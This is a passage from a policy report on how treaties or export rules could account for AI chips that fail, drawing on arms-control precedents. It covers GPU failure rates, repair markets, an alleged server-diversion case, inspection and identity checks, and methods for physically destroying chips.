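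Such chips are rare but take a long time to find. In a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from silent corruption and similar numerical problems to seven servers. Some investigations took several days. In one case the only symptom was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's two trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The engineers later built a test that runs the same training steps more than once and compares the results, which should be identical.

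Other chips give correct answers but work too slowly. One slow server delays all the others, because they have to finish each step together. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, and at least two of those three had repeatedly run slowly.

Whether one of these chips counts as broken can depend on its use. An owner could honestly call any of them useless for training, but an examiner who ran an ordinary program on one might see nothing wrong. The chip might also be good enough for answering users' questions with a finished model, because a slow GPU does not hold up thousands of others in that work.

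### How often chips fail

The best-known figures on AI chip failures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 58.7 percent of them to GPU problems. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026), the main causes were faulty GPUs, including their links (30.1 percent of the interruptions), and faulty stacked memory (17.2 percent).

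If each of the roughly 246 GPU problems had permanently disabled a different chip, Meta would have lost 1.5 percent of its GPUs in 54 days, or about ten percent a year. The true share was surely lower, because some of those GPUs will have recovered after a reset.

Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faulty memory now caused the most interruptions, 155 of 678, while faulty calculation by GPUs caused only 50. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs", so the rate of interruptions can fall while the number of chips taken out of service rises. A verifier who saw only the interruptions could wrongly conclude that an owner should have fewer chips to write off.

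The figures for Lablup's B200s cover 55 days, during which the cluster had 17 failures of all kinds. The report describes one GPU replacement, which followed the 254 memory repairs.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) has the clearest count of replacements, although for much older chips. It reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a model from 2017. Only eight incidents required a new part, which was an ordinary processor or a network card in seven cases and a GPU in one. With only one GPU replaced, the true rate could easily have been several times higher or lower.

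The table converts these counts to a common scale. The figures for Meta's later job assume eight GPUs in each server.

| System | What the operators counted | Events a year per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, up to 16,384 H100s | Interruptions blamed on GPUs | About 10 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from faulty stacked memory | 2.4 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from faulty calculation | 0.8 |
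| Lablup, 504 B200s | Failures of all kinds | 22 |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | GPU replacements described | 1.3 |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 used V100s | Incidents of all kinds | 45 |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 used V100s | GPUs replaced | 0.8 |

Other sources give quite different impressions. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of two to five percent a month, with the vendor needed to repair many of the failures. Those rates cover AI hardware in general, not just GPUs.

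The studies also disagree about memory. Cui and colleagues followed 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for 855 days and found memory over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, whereas memory was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's later job. But Cui and colleagues measured the average time between logged errors, mostly on A100s and the smaller A40, while Meta counted stopped jobs. Newer chips also have more memory that can fail. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which 96-gigabyte H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as 40-gigabyte A100s.

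No row in the table counts permanently dead chips. Operators need to know whether to replace a GPU, but have little reason to find out whether someone else could repair it. The two replacement counts are close to one GPU in 100 a year, and the number of dead chips was presumably no higher, but both counts are based on a single event. The rate probably also varies with a chip's age, model and workload.

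Even an annual failure rate of one percent would be a new problem for arms control accounting. The United States lost B-2 bombers at a rate not far below that between 2008 and 2022, but that came to only two aircraft. An owner of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 failures a year, or almost three a day. A verifier could not investigate each one the way Air Force investigators examined the wreck at Guam, and would have to rely partly on statistics.

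### From the server to the scrap dealer

Wen and colleagues describe the first steps after a failure at Google. Monitoring software detects a problem and takes the server out of service. The server then goes through many hours of tests. If it fails them, an AI model called HardwareDx diagnoses which part is at fault, and a technician carries out the repair the model specifies. The technician may first unplug the part and plug it back in, which can fix the fault. If the server fails the tests again, the technician may replace the part, and the cycle continues until the server passes or the case goes to an expert.

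Technicians sometimes swap the wrong part. When Google began using the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, its older diagnostic rules were right in only about 60 percent of repair jobs. Four months later, HardwareDx was right in 94 percent. So some of the parts technicians removed in the early months were probably sound. The repair records also contain mistakes, including actions that someone entered wrongly. A register of broken chips based on such records would contain errors even if nobody cheated.

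If a removed GPU is still under warranty, it normally goes back to the server maker or to Nvidia. The warranty usually lasts three years, and Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU, according to industry sources in *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. The owner then has as many working GPUs as before, but one of them has a new serial number. Hardware makers commonly repair returned products and send them to other customers as replacements. If a register wrote off a GPU on the day its owner returned it, the same GPU could be running uncounted in another data center a few months later. The successor states of the Soviet Union lost track of tanks in a similar way.

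Warranty returns are useful to a verifier because the maker has to supply a new GPU worth tens of thousands of dollars, which gives it a financial reason to check that the old one is really faulty. The maker is not fully independent, since it also wants to keep a large customer happy, and its checks end when the warranty does. The same industry sources said that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Many failures will therefore come after the warranty has expired, when only the owner decides what the GPU is still worth.

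At that point the owner can pay for a repair, keep the GPU for parts, sell it, or scrap it. A GPU that its first owner has written off as worthless may still have years of use left. *DumpsterCluster* used V100s that cost about $60 each to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. A scrap dealer who finds that a GPU works can earn more by selling it than by shredding it.

### Repairing banned chips in China

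About a dozen small companies in China repair smuggled Nvidia AI chips, according to two of them that spoke to Reuters in 2025. The United States banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, so Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace the ones smuggled in. One company, in Shenzhen, said it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a room for 256 servers where it could test them under realistic conditions. The other said it could repair up to 200 a month.

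The companies test software and fix fans, circuit boards and memory faults. It is less clear how a small workshop would repair an H100's memory, since the memory stacks are inside the chip package. Nvidia said that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

The prices suggest otherwise. The first company charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair. An H100 cost $45,000 to $53,000 on China's black market, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*, so a repair cost at most about six percent of the price of another chip. The companies had an interest in exaggerating their success, and neither gave the share of chips it could not repair, but customers would be unlikely to keep paying for repairs that did not work.

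Chinese workshops have also rebuilt Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards by soldering the processor and memory onto new boards with twice as much memory, which makes the cards more useful for AI. This is easier than working on an H100, because a gaming card's memory chips are separate from the processor. A card with a ruined board can therefore still supply a working processor.

This trade shows that New START's test of whether a repair costs too much would work badly for AI chips. An American cloud company might reasonably decide that a four-year-old H100 with a burned board is not worth a technician's time, even though the same GPU is well worth repairing for a buyer in Shenzhen who cannot legally get a new one. An owner could therefore honestly write off a chip as too expensive to repair and still put a repairable chip on the market.

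### Replica servers shown to inspectors

An American criminal case concerns fraud with hardware that never worked. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia GPUs to China without export licenses. The accused were one of the founders of the company that made the servers, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. The indictment did not name the company, which is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer of California and is not a defendant.

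The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use, and that large numbers went on to China in unmarked boxes. When the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly used some of the replicas again for a U.S. Department of Commerce inspection, after a broker and a helper had moved serial number labels onto them.

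The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026) and was still awaiting trial in December (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). On 8 December prosecutors added another defendant, whom they accuse of conspiring with the founder and the manager (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). The charges against these three remain unproven.

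The case shows that a serial number on a label proves little, because people can move labels. Under New START, by contrast, inspectors read a missile's number while standing next to the missile.

An inspector could have exposed the dummy servers by switching one on, but that test doesn't work for a GPU reported as broken, because nobody expects it to run. An owner who had diverted a working GPU could show a replica in its place or, more convincingly, a real GPU of the same model that had failed elsewhere. Broken GPUs should be easy to find, because a workshop that repairs 500 a month presumably also has some it could not repair. The inspector would then have to find out whether the broken GPU was the one on the register.

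## Reporting, handing over and examining an AI chip said to be broken

START's accident rules would suit AI chips after one change. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, the owner decided whether an item was lost or disabled beyond repair, and a dishonest owner had good reason to report it lost. A rule for chips should remove that choice by requiring the owner to produce any chip that still exists, whatever its condition, and the chip should stay on the count until it is destroyed. A chip should be classed as lost only if the owner cannot produce it, and the owner should then have to show what happened to it.

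This split also means that, as under START, nobody has to decide whether a broken chip is beyond repair. An owner can repair a chip it thinks is worth repairing, because the chip was never removed from the count.

The table sets out a procedure built on this split. Its time limits are suggestions, mostly borrowed from the treaties.

| Step | Suggested rule | False claim it guards against |
|---|---|---|
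| Register | The maker records every GPU's serial number and key before sale | The owner denies ever having had the chip |
| Report | The owner reports a broken GPU within 5 days and a missing one within 48 hours | The owner invents a failure later to explain a gap |
| Seal | The GPU goes into a numbered, tamper-evident container and still counts | The owner swaps the GPU or quietly repairs it |
| Hand over | The owner delivers its broken GPUs every month, or shows them on site | The owner reports a GPU that it has already sold |
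| Identify | An examiner compares the GPU with the register | The owner hands over a different dead GPU |
| Test | The examiner tries to start the GPU | The same, since a GPU that starts can prove its identity |
| Close | Both sides sign a record after the GPU's destruction | The GPU goes back to work under its old number |

### Registering the chip

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces American export controls, keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners. BIS could not build one from the license applications and export filings it already has, because these show how many chips a company has received over the years, and some of those chips may have left since. Data centers abroad that BIS has approved in advance, called Data Center Validated End Users,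 face stricter rules and must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Earlier proposals focused on the start of a chip's life. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that inspectors examine a random sample of an owner's chips for traces of forbidden training runs. Inspectors would miss training on chips they didn't know about, so Shavit also proposed that chip-producing countries monitor the supply chain and account for each chip. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists similar tools. Companies would document every transfer of components, and inspectors would visit chip plants to look for unauthorized production.

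Another reason a write-off rule requires access to the factories is that some newly made GPUs fail their first tests. A reject with a forged label would be an ideal stand-in for a working GPU that its owner has secretly sold. The maker should therefore register its rejects too, or destroy them under supervision.

The factory is also the best place to collect the evidence that an examiner will need years later, because the future owner cannot tamper with it there. The maker can photograph each package and store the information needed to check the chip's cryptographic key. It is too late to do this for GPUs already in use. Shavit noted that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2023, that many lacked the security features the scheme required, and that governments might be unable even to locate them. Owners could bring such chips in for photographs when registering them, but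 a dishonest owner would not bring them all.

Private ownership complicates the register. The arms treaties bound governments that owned their weapons, whereas most AI chips belong to companies, which may sell them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, current American law does not hold Nvidia and the server makers responsible once a reseller has sold the chips on, unless they know that the reseller means to divert them. A write-off rule should bind whoever the register names as the owner, and a seller should remain the named owner until the buyer confirms receipt. That would avoid the gap that the old Soviet tanks in Armenia fell into. In an agreement between states, each government would also answer to the others for the companies on its territory.

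### Reporting the failure and sealing the chip

START gave owners five days from the event to report it. A rule for chips would first have to define the event, because many faults disappear after a restart and reporting each one would overwhelm the verifier. The five days could start when a technician removes the GPU from its server or when it has been out of action for two weeks, whichever comes first. Five days is enough, because the owner's monitoring software already holds most of what the notice needs, such as the serial number, location, date and any error codes. Twice-yearly reports like those from validated data centers would be too slow, since a GPU taken out of the building in January could be moved around for six months before anyone asked about it.

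Satellites cannot track individual GPUs, but a verifier can partly make up for this by checking the location of working chips remotely. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its answer with its own key, and the delay shows how far away the chip can be at most. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives after two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometers of the server. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rough prototype has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version, but they warn that a determined owner could manipulate the delays. The larger problem here is that a broken chip stops answering. A smuggled chip that is switched off does not answer either, so this method cannot tell the two apart when the verifier has most reason to check.

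After reporting the failure, the owner's staff should seal the GPU in its container, photograph it and lock it in a cage. They may break the seal to try a repair, provided they record it, because a repaired GPU returns to use under its old number. As long as the GPU still counts toward the cap, an owner gains no extra place by falsely calling it broken. The owner might still gain in other ways, such as running the GPU where nobody can see what it computes or sending it to a country that is not allowed to have it. The sealed period therefore needs a limit, perhaps 90 days, and some supervision.

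Nuclear inspectors already have equipment for monitoring stored items. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the items. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require similar monitoring for working chips. If inspectors could not be sure what some AI hardware was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors or approved devices would continually check that it stayed off. A cage of broken GPUs should be easier to monitor than a hall of idle servers, because it is small and needs no power supply.

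### Handing the chip over or showing it on site

The owner can ship the sealed GPUs to an examiner or let the examiner visit the site where they are kept. Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar to shipping for chips in normal use. BIS would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or a similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch the chip from another country in time. If the chip came late or not at all, BIS would investigate.

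Their scheme has no separate rule for an owner who replies that the chip died last month and went to a scrap dealer. An owner who had sold the chip to a smuggler could give the same reply. If owners had to keep broken chips sealed until an examiner had seen them, this excuse would no longer work, because an owner whose chip had really died could send it in.

Few enough chips break that owners could hand them all over, but too many break for investigators to visit every failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of the GPUs a year. That is around half the rate in the smaller counts from Lablup and *DumpsterCluster*. At rates between 0.45 and one percent, an owner of 100,000 GPUs would hand over 450 to 1,000 a year, or roughly 40 to 80 a month. New START let owners collect the remains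 of several missiles for a single inspection, and a monthly delivery of broken chips would work the same way.

A visit makes more sense than sending the chips to an examiner when a flood has ruined a whole hall, or when a government refuses to send chips to a rival's embassy. But a visit costs more, and the owner can stage what inspectors see. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors were on site. They advise inspectors to get the names and credentials of the owner's representatives in advance and check them at the door. Live video is cheaper than a visit, and an examiner can ask the staff to do unexpected things to show that the picture is real. But when a GPU is dead, video can show little more than its label.

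Owners will object that broken hardware may contain their customers' data. A GPU holds much less of this data than a server, because its stacked memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, while the server's drives keep theirs. The owner should therefore hand over the GPU and keep the drives. Shavit's scheme would make this harder, because chips would occasionally save part of the AI model in their memory to long-term storage as evidence for inspectors. If that storage were on the GPU, handing it over could expose the model. A fault could also destroy the evidence, so an owner that had broken the training rules might want its chips to fail.

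Failure reports also reveal how many GPUs a company has and how well it maintains them, which its competitors would like to know. Under START, governments shared notices of accidents with each other but kept them secret from the public. A chip register could follow the same practice.

### Confirming which chip it is

The examiner now has to check whether the GPU, which may not start, is the one with the expected serial number. There are several ways to do this, but the most convincing one works only if the chip still runs.

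| Check | What the examiner does | Does it work on a dead GPU? | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Reads the label | Yes | Move the label |
| Cryptographic key | Asks the GPU to sign a random number | No, unless the part that holds the key still runs | Extract the key, which is very hard |
| Package marks | Compares engraving and fine scratches with the factory's photographs | Yes, unless fire has damaged the surface | Grind off the marks and engrave new ones |
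| X-ray | Looks at the dies, memory stacks and solder inside | Yes | Use a real GPU of the same model, if no earlier X-ray exists |
| Die inspection | Opens the package and examines the silicon under a microscope | Usually | Damage the die first |

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers to screen chips and the key, a secret number inside each chip, to confirm their identity. The examiner sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the examiner checks the signature against the maker's records. The random number is different each time, so a recording of an old answer won't work.

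Many GPUs that owners call broken could probably still pass this check. A GPU that has used up the spare rows in one section of its memory is unfit for a large training job, but it may well start and sign a number. If only the board has failed, a workshop might get the chip to sign by moving its package to a working board. The examiner should therefore test the chip's key first.

If a GPU does not respond, an X-ray would quickly expose an empty replica, but it would not reveal that a label had been moved to another real GPU of the same model. To tell two real GPUs apart, the examiner needs a feature that varies randomly and that the maker recorded beforehand. For example, solder joints often contain tiny bubbles in a random pattern, and an X-ray taken at the factory could serve as a fingerprint. A repair that melts the solder would change the pattern, so the repairer would have to supply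 a new image. Severe heat might also erase the pattern.

A laboratory can also open the package. Makers often store identifying data in microscopic fuses on the die, and a specialist may be able to read some of these without starting the chip. This ruins the GPU, which is due for destruction anyway, but it is slow, so it would suit only a few suspicious cases.

Chip designers may fear that an outside examiner who X-rays or opens their chips will learn their trade secrets. Competitors can already buy and examine GPUs that are on general sale in this way, so the added risk for those GPUs is modest. The examiner could also work in the maker's own laboratory and report only whether the GPU matched.

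No single check has to be perfect if dead GPUs are hard to obtain. A cheat who has sold a working GPU needs a dead one of the same model to hand over in its place. Today a repair workshop could probably supply one. But if every owner had to surrender its dead GPUs, and makers accounted for their rejects, the only sources would be chips outside the register, such as those that smugglers took abroad before registration began. A high price for dead H100s would then be a warning sign, since nobody has an honest reason to pay much for one.

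### Testing the chip and closing the record

An owner gains nothing by handing over a working GPU to be destroyed, so once the examiner has identified the GPU, briefly trying to start it is enough.

The results of these attempts are still worth keeping. An owner that had substituted a dead GPU would not want the examiner to use the key, and could apply too much voltage to ensure the chip never responded. Batches from honest owners should contain a fair number of GPUs that still start. If one owner's chips nearly always arrive too damaged to respond, the examiner has a reason to X-ray more of them.

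Some owners will want to keep a broken GPU, perhaps to study the fault or display it. START allowed something similar for weapons. The owner made the item inoperable and moved it to a place where the other side had 30 days to inspect it. If the owner later took the item off display, the owner had to eliminate it. The same rule would work for a few GPUs, but it should not cover many, because a GPU is small enough to carry out of the building in a bag.

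To close the record, the examiner and the owner's representative should sign a factual report with the serial number, the dates, the seal number and the result of each identity check. The GPU comes off the count only after it is destroyed. Nobody may then reuse its serial number, and makers, repairers and customs officers should be able to look up a list of closed serial numbers. If a working GPU later responds with the key of one reported destroyed, the earlier report was false.

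### Fires, floods and thefts

An owner that cannot hand over a GPU should have to provide more than the single notification START required. The CFE Treaty's timetable is a better model. The owner would send a short notice at once and full evidence within 90 days, and the GPU would still be counted while doubts remained.

Fires rarely destroy all trace of a GPU, because silicon melts at about 1,400 degrees Celsius, hotter than most building fires. A burned server should therefore leave dies and fragments that an examiner can count. The owner should leave the debris alone until the examiner has seen it or declined to come, a duty that the INF Treaty's accident rule lacked. Reports from the fire service and the insurer can confirm the fire, and the remains show how many GPUs were in it. If the owner claims that 800 GPUs burned and the examiner finds the remains of 600, the owner must still account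 for the other 200.

A flood usually leaves every GPU in its rack, so wet GPUs count as broken rather than lost, and the owner should present them all for examination. Some may work again after cleaning, which is another reason not to write them off on the day of the flood.

If a container falls off a ship, there may be nothing to examine. The best evidence is then the shipping company's tracking data, the bill of lading that lists the cargo, and the receiving warehouse's log. Avellar and Grunewald would use the same records to trace exports, but they warn that companies can forge them. The verifier should therefore get copies directly from the carrier and the insurer. Both may have to pay for the loss, so they have their own reasons to check it.

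Theft is the most awkward case. A missile on the seabed adds nothing to anyone's forces, but a stolen GPU probably still works and someone is likely to use it. Avellar and Grunewald, citing Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), point out that diverted chips are hard to track or reclaim. A dishonest owner could also arrange the theft with the buyer. The evidence should include a police report, camera recordings, door records and the insurance claim, and the register should mark the serial number as stolen.

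A police report shows only that the owner reported a theft, which a dishonest owner would also do. In an agreement between states, a stolen GPU should therefore keep counting toward its country's total until someone finds it or shows that it has left the country. If it stopped counting sooner, every theft, real or staged, would let the country own one more working GPU. The victim could still buy a replacement if the country had room under its limit.

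These rules are hard on an honest owner who loses both its GPUs and their records in a fire. A small allowance for unexplained losses, like the CFE Treaty's cap on accidental losses, would soften them.

### What American law already requires

U.S. export law already includes a version of the duty to produce a broken chip, in its rule on replacement parts. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to many countries. eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, in the U.S. government's online code of regulations, lets them send one-for-one replacement parts without a new license if the original equipment was exported lawfully. The old part must be "destroyed abroad or returned promptly" to the supplier. BIS's *How to Use License Exception RPL* repeats the condition in plainer language. eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*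 bars most license exceptions for advanced AI chips going to a long list of countries, including China, but keeps this one available.

The rule works much like START's rule for disabled missiles. A customer that falsely reports a broken GPU gains nothing, because it gets a new one only if the old one is returned or destroyed. Companies also generally can't use the exception to build up a stock of spares abroad, and the new part must not perform better than the old one.

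But the rule applies only when an exporter uses this exception to replace something, so an owner that scraps a GPU without ordering a replacement does not have to account for it under the rule. The rule also does not cover replacements inside the United States, set a deadline more exact than "promptly", or require anyone to examine the old part. A special record-keeping rule requires exporters to keep a certificate of destruction or return for certain other goods, such as explosives detectors and some military items, but not for AI chips. Adding AI chips to that list would be a small change with a clear benefit.

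The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, would add more duties. It cleared its first committee on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Representative Huizenga offered a revised text for the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By November, it was one of three chip bills that senators might add to the defense bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

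The June text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for every exported AI chip. It lists several kinds of mechanism but has no specific rule for chips that break or disappear. Each kind would handle a broken chip differently.

- Location checks by signal would get no answer from a dead GPU.
- Audits at the customer's site would find either a gap or a GPU with the right label that doesn't start.
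- Attestations by a trusted company, normally an American one, would confirm that all its chips are accounted for. The company would have to keep secure control of their repair and disposal. This is the only listed mechanism that mentions the end of a chip's life, and it depends largely on the company's word.

The Commerce Department could also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. This requirement would cover dead GPUs as well as smuggled ones. The text allows reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, but does not explain what should happen if the chip never recovers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage from the March version that made reporting compulsory. The June text only permits the department to require it.

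Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", because owners who know the date can prepare. With that warning, a cheating owner could buy a few dead GPUs and relabel them. The bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. If the record also included the chip's condition, it would begin to serve as a write-off register. A limit that also covered American data centers would need another law, because the bill exempts chips in the United States.

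In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to a congressman who supports the bill, representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, said privately that the company could meet them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending on the committee's version at $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

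Examining broken GPUs need not cost much either. If collecting, identifying and storing each one cost $500, an owner of 100,000 GPUs with 1,000 failures a year would pay $500,000 a year. That is 0.025 percent of the $2 billion its GPUs would cost at $20,000 each. Owners may care more about losing the resale value of repairable GPUs that they have to surrender. They could avoid that loss by selling those GPUs to another registered owner, which would add them to its own count.

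### Manufacturers or independent inspectors

Manufacturers could do most of the examining. They have the test equipment and factory records, and they already have a financial reason to check GPUs returned under warranty. The American rule on replacement parts also relies on suppliers to take back the old part or ensure it is destroyed.

A warranty return needs its own entry in the register. The customer may receive a new GPU before the old one arrives, and could have both for a few weeks. The old GPU should stay on the customer's count until the manufacturer confirms receipt, and then move to the manufacturer's. If the manufacturer repairs and resells it, the GPU keeps its number and the buyer takes over the entry. If the manufacturer scraps it, the same rules on examination and destruction apply as for any other owner.

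The arrangement is weaker after the warranty ends, when a false report no longer costs the manufacturer anything. People at the manufacturer may also help deceive inspectors, as prosecutors accuse one of the founders of the server maker Super Micro of doing. The arrangement is weaker still between rival states, because China is unlikely to accept Nvidia's word that an American company's GPUs are broken, and the United States is unlikely to accept Huawei's word about Chinese ones.

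Independent inspectors have no sales to protect and can examine a GPU of any age, but there are few of them. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and modern technology, and the system of accredited private auditors they want does not exist yet. Inspectors would also need the manufacturer's records to check a key or compare an X-ray.

Manufacturers should receive and identify the broken GPUs, and independent inspectors should re-examine a random sample from the same sealed containers. The manufacturer should not know in advance which GPUs the inspectors will choose. Under an international agreement, the inspectors would come from the other side or from a joint body. GPUs that no manufacturer will take back, including old models and those without a clear history, should go straight to the inspectors.

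Even good examiners can check only the chips an owner hands over. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA's early focus on checking individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Inspectors who receive 60 dead GPUs can confirm that those 60 are dead and registered. To find out whether others have left the building, someone also has to check that the GPUs the owner still lists as working are there.

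## Destroying a broken AI chip so that nothing usable remains

Someone might still repair a dead GPU after an examiner has matched it to the register. The GPU stays on the count until its owner eliminates it, so an accounting rule has to define what counts as eliminating a chip. START offers a test in its treatment of missiles from silos and submarines. It set no procedure for destroying them, but according to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis*, they stayed subject to the treaty until the owner made them inoperable, "precluding their use for their original purpose".

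A broken GPU passes half of this test because it no longer works. It passes the other half only if nobody can repair it, including someone with more skill or patience than the owner. An AI chip's original purpose is to calculate, so an owner who permanently disables three quarters of a GPU's circuits has not eliminated it, because the rest could still run a smaller AI model.

### Which parts must go and which the owner may keep

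The simplest rule is to destroy the whole package with everything bonded to it. The owner has to destroy every processor die, because the dies do the calculating, and a B200 has two of them. The memory stacks can't calculate, but someone repairing a chip with a working processor and dead memory would want them. Moving a stack to another package is very hard today, though it may become easier. Leaving the stacks intact would also make the destruction more complicated, because they sit right beside the processor.

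The owner could keep the circuit board once the chip package has been removed. START required countries to destroy a missile's canister, which looks much the same full or empty, but let them keep most of the launcher truck. A board is more like the truck, because anyone can see that the package is gone. However, someone could use a working board to repair a smuggled GPU whose own board has burned out, so owners should sell used boards only to manufacturers and other registered owners, and remove the serial number labels first. Coolers, fans and power supplies need no restriction.

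The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter. It forbids owners to salvage or resell any component of a decommissioned AI chip unless an international technical body authorizes it. That body could give a standing authorization for boards and coolers. The draft leaves the details of destruction to an annex it does not include.

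Such an annex might count an AI chip as eliminated once its owner has broken every processor die and memory stack into pieces smaller than a set size, in front of a witness who first confirmed the chip's identity.

### Drills, shredders and furnaces

| Method | What it leaves | What an observer can check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling or cracking the die | A damaged package, perhaps with sound memory | Whether the damage reached every die | Very low |
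| Crushing | A flattened package with broken silicon inside | The package's shape, but not each die | Low |
| Shredding to a set size | Grit | The size of the pieces, with a sieve | Moderate, for a special machine |
| Melting | Metal and slag | The furnace temperature, and that no dies remain | High, for a specialist plant |
| Blowing fuses or erasing keys | A GPU that looks untouched | Only that it does not start | Almost none |

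A hole through the middle of a processor die almost certainly ruins it, because silicon is brittle and cracks spread from the hole through the wiring. Proving that the drill hit the right place is harder. Manufacturers sell GPUs with faulty sections switched off, so damage to one corner might not ruin the chip. A hole in the processor also doesn't damage the memory.

Shredding avoids this problem because the observer only has to judge the result. The CFE Treaty similarly specified how many cracks a steel ball had to make in a tank. If a shredder and its upkeep cost $100,000 a year, an owner that destroyed 1,000 GPUs a year would pay $100 per GPU. Smaller owners could share a machine, and a smelter could buy the resulting grit for its copper and gold.

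Drilling is still useful before transport. Once an examiner has confirmed a GPU's identity at the data center, a technician could drill every die so that nobody has much reason to steal the GPU on its way to the shredder. Drilling any earlier would prevent the GPU from signing a message with its key, which is the best way to identify it.

### Why disabling a chip by software is not elimination

Software can burn out a microscopic fuse on the die to record a permanent setting that stops the chip from starting. It could also erase a cryptographic key that the chip needs to load its startup program. Either method takes seconds and leaves the circuits that do the calculating intact. The manufacturer might have a test mode that ignores the fuse, or a copy of the key, and an inspector would need secret design documents to rule this out.

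This resembles the dispute over the American submarine tubes, which Russia said the United States could convert back. The evidence would be even weaker for a chip, because if the GPU was already dead, an inspector who switched it on would see nothing happen whether or not it had been disabled. A completely dead GPU also can't carry out the command to burn its own fuse.

The New START protocol lists conversion and elimination as separate ways to remove an item from accountability. A chip rule should separate them too, and count a GPU disabled by software as converted at most. The draft AI treaty accepts "rendering permanently inoperable" as an alternative to destruction, so its annex should limit that phrase to physical damage. Software locks would still suit GPUs waiting to be shredded, because those GPUs are still counted.

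### Standards written to protect data

Governments already have detailed rules for destroying electronics, but they wrote them to protect secrets. The National Security Agency's (NSA) *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires staff to disintegrate the agency's classified solid-state devices in approved machines or burn them at more than 500 degrees Celsius. NSA's list of approved machines (2025) requires that the machines leave no piece with an edge longer than two millimeters.

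The two-millimeter limit would work well for AI chips. A die 28 millimeters square would end up in at least 196 pieces. Each piece might still contain hundreds of millions of transistors, but nobody could wire the pieces together again. Somewhat larger pieces would probably be just as useless, but machines that meet the two-millimeter limit already exist, and seven of the nine models on the list that are still in production can take circuit boards. An AI chip's package is large and may have a metal frame, so someone should test the machines on scrap packages first.

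The NSA's other methods are less suitable. Burning a GPU at 500 degrees would destroy its solder and plastics but not melt the silicon, so the dies could come out whole. The dies would probably not work, but an observer could not confirm that by looking. Under the manual, staff can also clear DRAM and SRAM, two common kinds of memory, by cutting the power for an hour, but this removes only the data and leaves the memory working.

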